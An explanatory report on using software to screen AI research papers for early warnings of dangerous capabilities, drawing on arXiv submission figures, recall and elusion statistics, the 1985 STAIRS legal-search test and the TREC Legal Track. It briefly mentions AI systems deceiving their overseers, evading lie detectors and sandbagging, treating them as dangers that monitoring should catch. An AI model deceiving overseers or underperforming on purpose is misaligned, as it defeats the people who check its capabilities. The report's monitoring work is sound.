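# Machine-assisted screening of research papers as an early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

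## What literature triage is and how its misses are measured

Literature triage is the sorting of a stream of research papers so that people read only a small part of it. Doctors and lawyers have long done something similar, because the few documents that matter to a medical question or a lawsuit can sit among tens of thousands that do not. AI research now has the same problem. Government institutes and company safety teams want to know promptly when a paper shows that AI systems can do something dangerous, and no team can read everything. Software could do most of the sorting, but its mistakes mostly end up in the pile that nobody reads, so a triage system can fail for years without anyone noticing.

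A system of this kind would work roughly as follows.

1. Collect. The system downloads new papers from the places where researchers post them. The biggest is arXiv, a server for preprints, which are papers that authors make public without waiting for peer review. The whole set of documents that the system searches or sorts is its corpus.
2. Search or filter. A keyword query, or a choice of subject categories, cuts the corpus down to papers that might conceivably matter.
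3. Rank or classify. Software scores each remaining paper for likely relevance or gives it a yes or a no. In some designs it keeps learning from the readers' labels as they work, a method known as active learning.
4. Pass to a reader. A person reads the papers with a yes, or works down the ranking until a stopping rule (a rule for when enough is enough) ends the work.
5. Escalate. If the reader thinks a finding is real and serious, it goes to someone who can test it, warn a developer or brief an official.

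Specialists call the ranking and reading steps technology-assisted review, in which software ranks or classifies documents and people label some or all of them. Products already cover the earlier steps. *No. 028* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on how AI affects science, lists a September 2026 feature of the research tool Elicit that runs literature-monitoring tasks daily or weekly and returns updated summaries. Finding out what a search missed is harder than running it every day.

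### What counts as an early warning

An early warning is a published finding that a dangerous AI capability exists or is close, noticed soon enough to act on. Essays about what AI might do one day don't count. A capability is dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of control. Examples are breaking into computer networks, helping to make a pathogen and deceiving the people who oversee the system. The finding can be a steep trend towards such a capability as well as an outright success.

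One hypothetical paper reports that a model anyone can download broke into a realistic company network without human help, a task on which the previous year's models made no progress. This result is an early warning. Another paper presents a new set of hacking exercises and reports that every current model fails nearly all of them. This is a near miss, because the result is useful as a baseline but gives no cause for alarm. A keyword filter would treat the two papers alike because their abstracts would share most of their vocabulary.

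Real titles are no easier to classify. arXiv's listing for its AI category, *Authors and titles for July 2026*, includes *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, by Sengupta. The phrase "self-evolving" would trigger many filters, but "certificates" suggests a safeguard. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski, Adam-Day and colleagues, in the same listing, is harder. A lie detector here is software that tries to tell when a model's answer is dishonest. The title doesn't show whether larger models get better at evading the detector, which would make the paper an early warning about deception, or whether detectors keep working as models grow, which would make it a near miss and rather good news. *Auto-FL-Research*, by Roth, Xu, Chen and colleagues, is about AI agents that search for algorithms in federated learning, where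 many machines train one model without pooling their data. This is a kind of automated AI research, but it covers only one narrow branch, so most readers would probably call it a near miss unless the agents had clearly outdone human researchers.

Evaluators score a screening process against reference labels, which are human judgements of whether each paper is relevant. Two careful readers may disagree about a borderline paper, so every measure of performance depends on whose label is used.

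### How many papers there are

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new limit on submissions, reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make some aspects of research faster and easier, and calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what a reasonable submission rate now is.

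Since October 1, 2026, a researcher has been able to submit at most two papers per calendar month and have at most three active submissions at a time, Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. 闻乐 (2026) explains in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that a rejected paper still counts toward the monthly limit, but that a submission counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. A group of five could therefore still post ten joint papers a month by taking turns.

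Submissions have not fallen so far. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have had some effect, since October may be a busy month. In 2025, new computer science papers rose by 7% between September and October, based on the monthly counts in arXiv's *Article statistics for 2025*. Either way, a triage system needs capacity for more than 40,000 papers a month from this server alone.

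How much of this is AI research is harder to say, and published sources disagree about what the growth figure covers. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, says submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years, and 闻乐 gives the same figure. Gault applies the sixfold growth to all of computer science, which cannot be right. Computer science had 8,432 new papers in January 2025, its quietest month that year, and six times that number is more than arXiv received in all subjects in September 2026.

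The AI category's listing for July 2026 has 4,580 entries, compared with 1,704 in *Authors and titles for cs.AI in Oct 2022*. This is less than a threefold rise in almost four years, while the growth figure shows a sixfold rise in two. The two measures should not be mixed. They probably differ because the listings count papers that passed moderation, including those cross-listed from other categories, while the growth figure counts submissions to the AI category itself.

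At the July rate, about 55,000 papers would appear in a year. That undercounts AI research, because much of it is listed under machine learning, language, vision, robotics or security without a cross-listing. Computer science as a whole is too broad, with 136,823 papers plus 15,395 cross-listings in 2025. A reasonable working estimate between the two is 100,000 papers a year. At five minutes each, reading the abstracts alone would take over 8,300 hours, or a year's full-time work for four people.

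### Recall, precision and elusion

Suppose the corpus holds 100,000 papers, 100 of them relevant. The triage system flags 2,000 papers for a reader, and 50 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a reader | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Excluded pool | 50 | 97,950 | 98,000 |
| Whole corpus | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The excluded pool is the set of documents that the process rejects and nobody reads. Four ratios describe the result.

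$$\text{prevalence} = \frac{\text{relevant papers in the corpus}}{\text{all papers in the corpus}} = \frac{100}{100{,}000} = 0.1\%$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant papers flagged}}{\text{all papers flagged}} = \frac{50}{2{,}000} = 2.5\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant papers flagged}}{\text{relevant papers in the corpus}} = \frac{50}{100} = 50\%$$

$$\text{elusion} = \frac{\text{relevant papers in the excluded pool}}{\text{all papers in the excluded pool}} = \frac{50}{98{,}000} \approx 0.05\%$$

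Lawyers call prevalence "richness", and medical researchers call recall "sensitivity". Precision measures the burden on the reader, who here goes through 40 papers for each one that matters. Recall measures the share of the papers that matter that the screening finds, and finding them is its purpose.

Elusion is the number to be careful with. A manager who hears that only one in every 1,960 rejected papers was relevant will conclude that the system works very well, yet it has lost half of all the warnings. The figure is tiny because relevant papers were rare to begin with. A system that flagged nothing at all would have an elusion of 0.1%, which also sounds excellent, and a recall of zero. Elusion therefore means little until someone sets it beside prevalence:

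$$1 - \text{recall} = \frac{\text{elusion}}{\text{prevalence}} \times \text{share of the corpus excluded}$$

In the example, the missed share is 0.051% divided by 0.1%, times 0.98, or 50%. For a recall of 95%, elusion would have to fall to about 0.005%. Elusion therefore differs by less than 0.05 percentage points between a system that misses half the relevant papers and one that misses a twentieth. A random audit of 1,000 excluded papers would not reliably detect even the system that misses half, because about six times in ten the sample would contain no relevant papers.

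Overall accuracy misleads in the same way. The system in the example sorts 98% of all papers correctly. Flagging nothing would score 99.9%.

Improving recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. If the operator flags 10,000 papers instead of 2,000, the system will probably catch more of the warnings, but readers will have five times as many papers to read. The operator has to judge the right balance by weighing the harm of missing a paper against the value of an hour of a reader's time.

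### Losses along the chain

The recall in the example covers only papers that were in the corpus. Some warnings never get that far, and others drop out at the search step before any software has scored them. Suppose that 80% of all warnings enter the corpus, that the search keeps 90% of those, and that screening keeps 95% of what the search has kept:

$$0.80 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.684$$

Of 100 warnings, 80 are in the corpus, the search finds 72 of those, and the screening software passes about 68 to a reader. A vendor could truthfully advertise 95% recall for this software even though the whole system misses almost a third of the warnings. Perfect screening would raise the share that reaches a reader only from 68% to 72%, while getting 95% of warnings into the corpus instead of 80% would raise it to 81%. If readers recognise nine in ten of the warnings they see, the system catches about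 62 of the original 100.

Multiplying the percentages is valid only if each one is measured on the papers that passed the previous step. Recall measured on a test set of easy, well-labelled papers is the wrong figure to use for the screening step, because the papers that reach that step in practice may be harder.

The 80% figure is invented, but the kind of loss it represents does occur. In November 2025 SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, paused new submissions on AI topics to relieve its moderators. For about three months, according to its director Cohen (2026), it rejected papers about AI models and their testing, and accepted only some empirical social science on AI, case by case. Any capability finding in the rejected papers had to appear elsewhere or wait.

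arXiv has tightened its own entrance several times. Its computer science section now takes review articles and position papers only after peer review, though The Decoder, a news site on AI, points out that regular research papers are unaffected, and those are where most capability findings would be. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, Gault reports, where an academic email address used to be enough. The cap adds a wait for anyone whose third paper of the month happens to be the important one. None of these rules targets early warnings, and there is no sign that they have blocked one so far. They do make the corpus a product of moderation policy, which can change between one month and the next.

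The search step misses relevant papers when its categories are too narrow, because evidence of what AI can do increasingly appears in papers that are not about AI. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that 6% of arXiv's mathematics preprints in August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A system that collected only papers in the AI categories would miss all of these preprints except those cross-listed there. A proof is not dangerous in itself, but a cryptography or chemistry paper might just as easily report that a model helped break an encryption scheme or design a toxin.

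Sampling the excluded pool cannot reveal any of these losses, because a paper that never entered the corpus is not in the pool. To estimate them, someone has to search by another route and look for papers missing from the corpus.

### Why law and medicine, and where the comparison strains

Most search tools serve people who want a few good results, but in legal discovery and systematic review, missing documents can change the outcome. In legal discovery, the parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and those who miss some risk penalties. In systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on a medical question. *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes* (Stevenson and Bin-Hezam, 2023) treats both as the problem of finding as many of the relevant documents as possible, preferably all, without reading everything. Review teams write search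 queries that favour recall over precision, so they may have to screen tens of thousands of results by hand.

Because missed documents matter so much, both fields have had to develop ways of estimating how many there are. Reviewers set a target recall, the minimum share of relevant documents that they aim to find before they stop. Statisticians have worked out how to judge from a partial reading whether a team has reached that target. Some of this work is on the scale that AI monitoring would need. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam describe two public health reviews, each with more than 800,000 documents, in which Shemilt and colleagues sampled the unread documents to estimate how many relevant ones remained. AI monitoring has no comparable record of measured misses, so the evidence has to come from these older fields, though it transfers imperfectly.

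Relevant papers are rarer in AI monitoring than in law or medicine. Low prevalence already causes trouble in those fields, where Stevenson and Bin-Hezam note that it makes a suitable control set of labelled documents hard to assemble. But a medical team starts with the results of a search on one narrow question, which contain a higher share of relevant studies than the literature as a whole. A monitor of AI research watches for many kinds of danger across a whole field, and the true warnings in a year may number in the tens or fewer. If 10 of the 100,000 papers were relevant instead of 100, a system that missed half of them would have an elusion of 0.005%, the same figure that meant 95% recall in the earlier example. Each relevant paper would also change recall by ten percentage points, so finding or missing one by luck could make a system look good or bad.

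What counts as a warning about AI also keeps changing, because it depends on what AI could already do the month before. A review team, by contrast, writes down its question and criteria before it starts, and a study of a given drug in a given group of patients is as relevant in the last month of screening as in the first. By Abrishami's figures, 4% of mathematics preprints acknowledged some use of AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August, so a paper that stood out in spring was ordinary by the end of summer. Software trained on last year's labels will keep flagging what was surprising then, and it has no examples of dangers that nobody has yet described.

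Recall as law and medicine define it also ignores timing, so a paper found on day 200 counts the same as one found on day two. A review team that finds a clinical trial three months late can add it to the next update, where it is about as useful as before. But a warning about an AI capability may be useless once the capability is in wide use. Delays start before triage. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that the flood of low-quality submissions can hold up good papers "for days or weeks". A weekly search and a reader's backlog add further delay. For early warning, recall should count a paper as found only if it reaches a reader in time to act. If 20 of the papers found in the example arrived too late, only 15 of the 50 relevant papers would count, and recall would be 30%.

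## The 1985 STAIRS test of computer search by lawyers

The best-known measurement of how much a computer search misses comes from a lawsuit over the Bay Area Rapid Transit system, the rail network around San Francisco. In the late 1970s, one of the engineering contractors that built it was defending itself against claims of cost overruns and missed deadlines. Its lawyers managed the evidence with STAIRS, an IBM program that stored the text of documents and retrieved those containing the words a user typed. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, measured how much of the relevant evidence the lawyers could find with STAIRS. The lawyers believed they were finding more than 75% of the relevant documents on each question, but on average they found about 20%.

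### How the test worked

The database held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages. The two principal defence lawyers in the case wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned each request into a formal query and sent paper copies of the results to the lawyer who had asked. The lawyer graded each document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and decided whether to continue the search. Every request took several rounds. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied, meaning that he or she believed it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had set that figure as the minimum they needed to defend the case.

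Blair (1996), in *STAIRS Redux*, a retrospective on the test, adds details that make the result more surprising. The lawyers and paralegals had personally picked the documents out of a larger set over a year, so they were searching material they had already seen. IBM thought well enough of them to have them demonstrate STAIRS to potential customers. But the parties had just settled the suit when the test took place, so the lawyers no longer needed the evidence and may have been readier to call a search finished.

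Blair and Maron scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their sampling and look for bias. Mean precision was 79% and mean recall was 20%. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%, and only one request reached the lawyers' target. The searches did better on the vital documents, but the lawyers had said they needed all of those. Blair (1986), in *Full Text Retrieval*, puts recall for the vital documents at 48%. That figure excludes 13 requests for which no vital document was found. If the database held at least one for each of the 13, recall drops to 33%.

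### How the evaluators estimated the misses

Precision was easy to calculate because the lawyers had graded everything the searches retrieved. For recall, Blair and Maron also had to estimate how many relevant documents were still in the database. Sampling the whole database was impractical because so few documents were relevant. They estimated the share at below 2% for most requests, and Blair's retrospective says there were typically 100 to 200 relevant documents per request, or 0.25% to 0.5%. If a search had missed 120 documents out of 40,000, a random sample of 500 would contain one or two of them on average, and about one time in five it would contain none. As a control, the evaluators drew some documents at random from the whole collection and found no missed relevant documents among them.

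The evaluators therefore sampled documents from where the searches were most likely to have missed relevant ones. Suppose the final query asked for documents containing all of the terms A, B, C and D. A document with A, B and C but not D fails the query, though it is probably about a similar subject. Four terms give 14 such combinations of present and absent terms, not counting the original query and the documents with none of the terms, and each combination defines a separate set of documents. The evaluators also added synonyms for the terms. They drew random samples from these sets and gave them to the lawyers, who did not know that these were not their own search results. To test whether the grading was consistent, the evaluators later sent some batches a second time. No document changed from relevant to irrelevant or vice versa.

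The relevant share of each sample, multiplied by the size of the set, gives an estimate of the misses in that set. If $f$ is the number of relevant documents found, $m_1$ the number missed in the sampled sets and $m_2$ the number missed everywhere else, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{f}{f + m_1 + m_2} \le \frac{f}{f + m_1}$$

Blair and Maron could estimate $m_1$ but not $m_2$, so they calculated the right-hand side. With 30 documents found and 120 missed in the sampled sets, it is 30/150, or 20%. If another 50 relevant documents lay elsewhere, true recall would be 30/200, or 15%. The published 20% is a maximum, apart from sampling error in $m_1$, which could make it too high or too low. The evaluators thought they might have found fewer than half of the missed documents.

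Sormunen (2000), in *A Method for Measuring Wide Range Performance of Boolean Queries*, objects that some of these sets are usually too big to examine, and that Blair never explains how to choose which to leave out. This is a fair criticism of the method as a standard for comparing systems, but it weakens the main result less, since leaving out a set tends to make recall look better than it was. Cost is probably the bigger reason few have repeated the test. It took two researchers and six support staff six months, and cost almost half a million dollars.

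### Why the searches missed so much

Searchers could not foresee which words the relevant documents would use. For a request about an accident, the paralegals searched for "accident" along with the relevant names. People who were critical of what had happened used that word, but those who had been involved preferred "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". Some relevant documents discussed only the technical causes, and others were written before the accident.

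Another request was about "trap correction". The evaluators discovered that other documents referred to the same thing as "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". They were still finding new names when they ran out of time, after more than 40 hours of searching. A search for "steel quantity" missed documents that gave counts of girders and beams instead.

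*The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) reports a study in which people named objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. A lawyer who can try several synonyms has an easier task than matching a single term, but must still think of the right ones.

Adding more alternatives to the query would have helped, except that many single words retrieved over 10,000 documents. To get a readable number, the searchers required several terms to appear together, and each extra requirement excluded some relevant documents. Blair and Maron illustrate this with a query of two terms. The searcher thinks of the first with probability 0.6 and a relevant document contains it with probability 0.7. For the second term the figures are 0.5 and 0.6. The chance that the query retrieves a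 given relevant document is then

$$0.6 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.126$$

With five terms, and each probability at 0.7, the chance of retrieving a relevant document falls to $0.7^{10}$, or under 3%. The calculation assumes that the probabilities are independent, which is doubtful, and it covers a single query, while the lawyers pooled the results of many. It explains why recall falls as queries get narrower, but it can't predict the 20% recall measured in the test.

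STAIRS also had a thesaurus, which an engineer had spent 18 months compiling at a cost of about $150,000. According to Blair's retrospective, it led to no relevant documents that ordinary searching had missed. It linked engineering terms, but the lawyers needed the many ways people had talked about the legal issues.

### Why the lawyers were so confident

The lawyers saw only what the searches retrieved, about four-fifths of which was relevant, and they had no sign of the relevant documents the searches had missed. Blair calls this the "fallacy of abundance", a term he takes from the information scientist Don Swanson. Swanson used it in 1960 to describe the mistaken impression that little remains hidden on a subject because so much turns up.

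Blair's 1986 article finds that mistaking precision for recall does not fully explain why the lawyers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. On several requests, more than 75% of the first batch was relevant, and the lawyers still asked for more. Where they accepted the first batch, mean precision was 85%, not significantly above the overall 79%. Memory probably played a part too. The lawyers sometimes said they remembered more relevant documents than they had found and kept searching, but they always finished believing they had reached 75%. They remembered the gist of what they had read, but a STAIRS search required the exact words.

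Blair and Maron also tested whether recall would improve if the lawyers searched at the terminal themselves instead of relying on paralegals. They had the lawyers repeat five completed requests, picked at random. Mean recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% when the paralegals had searched for the same five. On one request it rose from 4.2% to 26.4%, and on another it fell from 19.4% to 10.3%. The difference in means was not statistically significant, though a test on five requests could have detected only a very large difference. The lawyers' recall was far below 75% even though they had the advantage of having already graded the paralegals' results.

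### Salton's objection and Blair's replies

Gerard Salton, a Cornell computer scientist and pioneer of automatic text retrieval, argues in *Another Look at Automatic Text-Retrieval Systems* (1986) that 20% recall at such high precision is typical of working systems and even rather good. He says searchers who need high recall should broaden their queries and accept lower precision. As evidence, he cites an earlier test of MEDLARS, the US National Library of Medicine's medical search service, which relied on human indexers, and another on a NASA collection of aerospace papers.

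| Test | Documents | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAIRS | about 40,000 | 20% | 79% |
| MEDLARS, narrow searches | over 700,000 | 19% | 80% |
| MEDLARS, average | over 700,000 | 58% | 50% |
| MEDLARS, broad searches | over 700,000 | 89% | 20% |
| NASA, words in titles and abstracts | 44,000 | 78% | 63% |
| NASA, human index terms | 44,000 | 56% | 74% |

The broad MEDLARS searches retrieved only 500 to 600 documents each, which would not have overwhelmed users. Salton also points out that Blair and Maron had not tested the human indexing they recommended over full-text search.

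Blair and Maron had partly anticipated the first point. They wrote in 1985 that some combination of terms would always retrieve the right documents, but that a user is no more likely to find it than to guess the combination of a lock. They published a full reply as *Full-text information retrieval* (Blair and Maron, 1990). Blair's own articles dispute the comparison with earlier tests, which estimated recall by unreliable methods, such as asking experts which relevant documents a search had missed. The less persistently an evaluator looks for missed documents, the higher recall appears to be. "A sloppy evaluator can make an entire career out of bad recall estimations," Blair wrote in 1996. A check in modern legal review has also overstated recall. The retrospective also cites a study by Dabney that found similarly poor results in searches of case law. Blair concedes that plain full-text search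 is arguably better than nothing now that most documents start out in electronic form, whereas typing them into STAIRS had cost $26 each.

Salton was right that the STAIRS test offers no evidence for human indexing. But the defence of 20% recall as normal does not address the lawyers' false belief that their recall was over 75%. Searchers who believe this will stop instead of broadening the query, as they could if they knew their recall was 20%.

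Sormunen's later experiment also suggests that broadening a query has limits. It used about 54,000 Finnish newspaper articles and 35 search topics. A program worked out the best possible queries from articles already known to be relevant, so the results didn't depend on a searcher's guesses. Precision still fell steeply at full recall, because a few relevant articles left an important concept unstated. In a sample of 18 topics, a query built on one concept could in principle retrieve every relevant article for 17 topics, but a query that required two concepts could do so for only eight.

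### What carries over to AI papers

The 20% figure does not apply to research papers, which have titles and abstracts and whose authors want colleagues to find them, unlike an engineer writing about an "unfortunate situation". The NASA collection is closer to research papers than the lawsuit documents are, and word search did much better on it, although Salton does not explain how that test counted missed documents.

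The vocabulary problem does carry over to screening research papers. When a model does badly on a test on purpose, one author may call it "sandbagging" and another "strategic underperformance". Concepts that a paper never states are even harder to search for. A paper on automatic program repair might show that a model can find exploitable flaws in widely used software, but describe this as progress in software maintenance and never mention attacks. A query that requires both a capability and a word for danger would miss it, just as the search for "steel quantity" missed the documents about girders. The same query would also retrieve many safety papers that report nothing alarming.

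Modern semantic search removes part of this problem. It represents the query and each paper as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, so a paper can match without sharing any words with the query. Blair's retrospective describes a forerunner, "concept retrieval", which only five of the 85 commercial products in a 1992 industry survey offered. A semantic search would probably connect "accident" with "incident" or "difficulty". It would have more trouble with "air truck", a private name whose meaning appears only in other documents, or with a danger that follows from a table of scores but is never described in the text. Tay points out in *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search* that some AI search tools use a language model only to write the query, and the search itself may still match words.

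Semantic search also doesn't solve the lawyers' other problem, because a person still sees only the top of the ranking, which nearly always looks good. The evaluators' sampling method could help. In the earlier example of 100,000 papers, a system flags 2,000 and finds 50 of the 100 relevant ones. If 30 of the 50 missed papers were among the next 2,000 in the ranking, a random sample of 400 from the whole excluded pool would probably contain none of the missed papers, but 400 from those next 2,000 would contain about six. That would imply about 30 missed papers in those 2,000 and a maximum recall of 50/80, or 63%, which is enough to reject a claim of 95%. A high maximum would not show that recall was high, however, because the remaining missed papers could be further down the ranking.

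## The TREC comparisons of human and machine document review

The STAIRS test was expensive and measured only one team's searches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) holds the annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which spreads the cost of such measurements over many participants. Research groups and companies run their search systems on the same documents and questions. TREC's Legal Track, which began in 2006, imitated the search for evidence in lawsuits. Its Total Recall Track, in 2015 and 2016, tested how quickly a system could find nearly every relevant document.

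In the best-known result, two teams using software read about 2% of a collection and found at least as many relevant documents as people reading all of it would probably have found, with far fewer false alarms. Their systems date from 2009 and judged documents mainly by the words in them, whereas lawyers now also use generative models.

### How the 2009 Legal Track judged relevance

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes an exercise with 569,034 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The organisers invented a lawsuit and wrote seven requests for documents, which TREC calls topics. Eleven teams, eight of them commercial, each took one to four topics and submitted the messages they considered relevant. The organisers then scored the submissions in five steps.

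1. Define. A senior lawyer, the Topic Authority, decided what counted as relevant to a topic. Each team could consult this lawyer for up to ten hours.
2. Sample. The organisers grouped the messages by which teams had submitted them. With four teams this gives 16 groups, from the messages that all four chose to those that none chose. They drew a random sample from each group, about 2,700 to 4,000 messages per topic.
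3. Label. Reviewers read the sample with written guidelines. Most were law students on four of the topics and professional document reviewers on the other three.
4. Appeal. The teams saw these labels and could challenge any of them before the Topic Authority, whose decision was final.
5. Estimate. Each sampled message stood for a number of unsampled ones in its group.

The last step makes recall estimates sensitive to single messages. On the topic of "prepay transactions", a kind of commodity deal, the organisers sampled 1,927 of the 562,971 messages that no team had chosen, so each sampled message stood for about 292. Only one was relevant in the end, but it added 292 to an estimated total of 1,524 relevant messages. Without it, the University of Waterloo team's estimated recall would have been 96% instead of 78%. The published 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 100%.

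### People and software on five topics

The reviewers in the third step had in effect carried out a manual review. Maura Grossman, a lawyer, and Gordon Cormack, a computer scientist at Waterloo, saw that they could score it against the final labels in the same way as any team's submission. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared the reviewers with Waterloo on four topics and with H5, a San Francisco search company, on a fifth. Besides recall and precision they used F1, a combined score that stays close to the lower of the two:

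$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{recall} \times \text{precision}}{\text{recall} + \text{precision}}$$

Each cell in the table gives the technology-assisted result first and the manual one second.

| Topic | Team | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Waterloo | 78% / 76% | 91% / 5% | 84% / 10% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | Waterloo | 67% / 80% | 88% / 27% | 76% / 40% |
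| Financial forecasts | Waterloo | 87% / 25% | 69% / 13% | 77% / 17% |
| Destruction of documents | H5 | 76% / 37% | 84% / 26% | 80% / 30% |
| Football and gambling | Waterloo | 76% / 79% | 91% / 89% | 83% / 84% |
| Average | | 77% / 59% | 85% / 32% | 80% / 36% |

The teams' precision was clearly higher than the reviewers' on every topic but football. The differences in recall were statistically significant only for forecasts and document destruction, and the difference in average recall was not significant. The teams were aiming for a high F1 rather than high recall. For early warning, where recall matters most, the safe reading is that the two teams did about as well as the reviewers or better, while reading only 1.9% of the documents on average.

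Manual review had a precision of only 5% on prepay transactions because relevant messages were so rare. Of the 1,927 sampled messages that no team had chosen, reviewers marked 72 as relevant, and at most one of those was. That is an error rate of just under 4%, but each sampled message represented 292 in the collection, so it implies about 21,000 false alarms, compared with some 1,500 relevant messages.

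The Waterloo team first searched by hand and labelled about 12,500 documents, at 22 seconds each. They then labelled about 50,000 more, at three seconds each, in the order ranked by a program adapted from spam filtering. The work took 118 hours for all four topics together. H5 instead reviewed 20,000 documents to write a large number of narrow queries, each of which might match only a few documents, nearly all of them relevant. It also measured recall along the way and revised the queries, which the STAIRS searchers never did. People on both teams did a lot of reading and judging, so the result is not evidence that software can run unattended.

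### How far to trust the comparison

Grossman and Cormack chose two teams out of eleven because they were the most likely to beat manual review. They multiplied their p-values by eleven to correct for this choice, and the main differences remained significant. The correction accounts for lucky results, but the two teams were still not typical. The organisers considered the scores unreliable on one topic, where the teams had made few appeals. Of the 20 submissions on the other six topics, half had a recall below 50%, and the lowest was 3%. A buyer of review software in 2009 could easily have ended up with something worse than the manual reviewers.

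The final labels also depended on one lawyer per topic, and Grossman and Cormack had both taken part in the evaluation they analyzed. Grossman was the Topic Authority for document destruction, the topic on which H5 did well after more than five hours of consultation. Cormack worked on Waterloo's entry. Appeals add to the problem because the teams submitted written arguments, while the reviewers could not defend their labels. On the five topics, Waterloo and H5 appealed between 56% and 98% of their disagreements with the reviewers and won between 82% and 98% of those appeals. Hedin and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.86) between the share of disagreements a team appealed and the improvement in its score, though they note that a team with a good grasp of the topic would do well at both.

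Grossman and Cormack reply that reviewers' errors that nobody appealed stayed in the final labels and counted as correct, which favoured the reviewers. That is true, but a lawyer who hears only one side's argument may still be too ready to agree with it.

A better reply is their examination of 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two topics. They classed 65% as plain mistakes, 31% as misreadings of the guidelines and only 4% as debatable. One missed email asked a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues, which is hard to attribute to a difference of opinion because the document request named fantasy football. The percentages deserve less weight than this example, since they did the classifying themselves and 160 of the 211 documents came from Grossman's own topic.

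The reviewers' task was in some ways easier than a real manual review. About 7% of the messages in the prepay sample were relevant, compared with 0.3% of the collection, and people tend to overlook more when there is less to find. On the other hand, only one reviewer read each document, and a careful law firm might have had a second person check. Results from five topics in one company's email can't show what the best possible manual review would achieve, but they do refute the belief that a person who reads every document will find nearly everything.

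### Continuous active learning

Waterloo's method developed into a standard algorithm called continuous active learning. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam describe it as a loop.

1. Seed. The user supplies a relevant document, or a description of the topic that the program treats as one.
2. Train. A classifier learns from the labels so far which features, such as words, distinguish relevant documents.
3. Rank. The classifier scores every unread document for likely relevance.
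4. Label. A person reads the top batch and labels each document.
5. Repeat. The program adds the new labels to its training data and returns to the second step, until a stopping rule ends the work.

At the start the classifier has no irrelevant examples to learn from. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, explain that a widely used version solves this by presuming that 100 random documents are irrelevant in the first round. The first batch is a single document, and each later batch is about a tenth larger than the one before:

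$$B_k = B_{k-1} + \left\lceil \frac{B_{k-1}}{10} \right\rceil, \qquad B_1 = 1$$

The brackets mean rounding up. By round 33 the reader receives 104 documents at a time and has labelled 991 in total. Small early batches let each label affect the next choice of documents while the classifier still has little training data.

Two rival methods choose the training documents differently. In passive learning, the classifier has no part in the choice, and people may label a random sample. In uncertainty sampling, people label the documents for which the classifier's predictions are least certain. With either method, someone has to decide when the classifier has had enough training, and it then sorts the remaining documents.

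In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2014) compared continuous active learning, uncertainty sampling and passive learning, which trains on randomly chosen documents. They used four topics from the 2009 track and four real legal matters, and left out H5's method because it used no machine learning. Active learning that started from a simple keyword search needed significantly less human reading than passive learning to reach any given recall, and continuous active learning generally did better than uncertainty sampling. Cormack and Grossman were testing a method of their own, but the advantage over random training is easy to understand when relevant documents are rare. If one paper in 1,000 is an early warning, a random training sample of 1,000 papers will contain about one example to learn from.

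A method that keeps looking for documents like those it has already found might miss a whole category of relevant ones. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Multi-Faceted Recall of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, tested this in simulations on topics with several distinct facets and found high recall for every facet. This is some evidence that an AI monitor looking for both cyberattacks and deception would find papers on both. It is weaker evidence that the monitor would find a danger nobody has yet described, since the first paper on it could stay far down the ranking.

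### The Total Recall baseline

The Total Recall Track tested such systems without live reviewers. Whenever a team's program submitted a document, a server returned the label people had already given it, and the program could learn from the label before choosing its next document. The goal was to find as many relevant documents as possible with as few submissions as possible.

According to TREC's *total recall* page, the organisers released a baseline program in April 2015, before the first round. Abstracts in NIST's *Proceedings* describe it as a continuous active learning system that Cormack and Grossman had built as co-coordinators of the track. It needed no tuning for a new topic. Cormack and Grossman had removed all tuning settings in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), so a user had to supply only a short query, a description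 or one relevant document to start, and then the labels.

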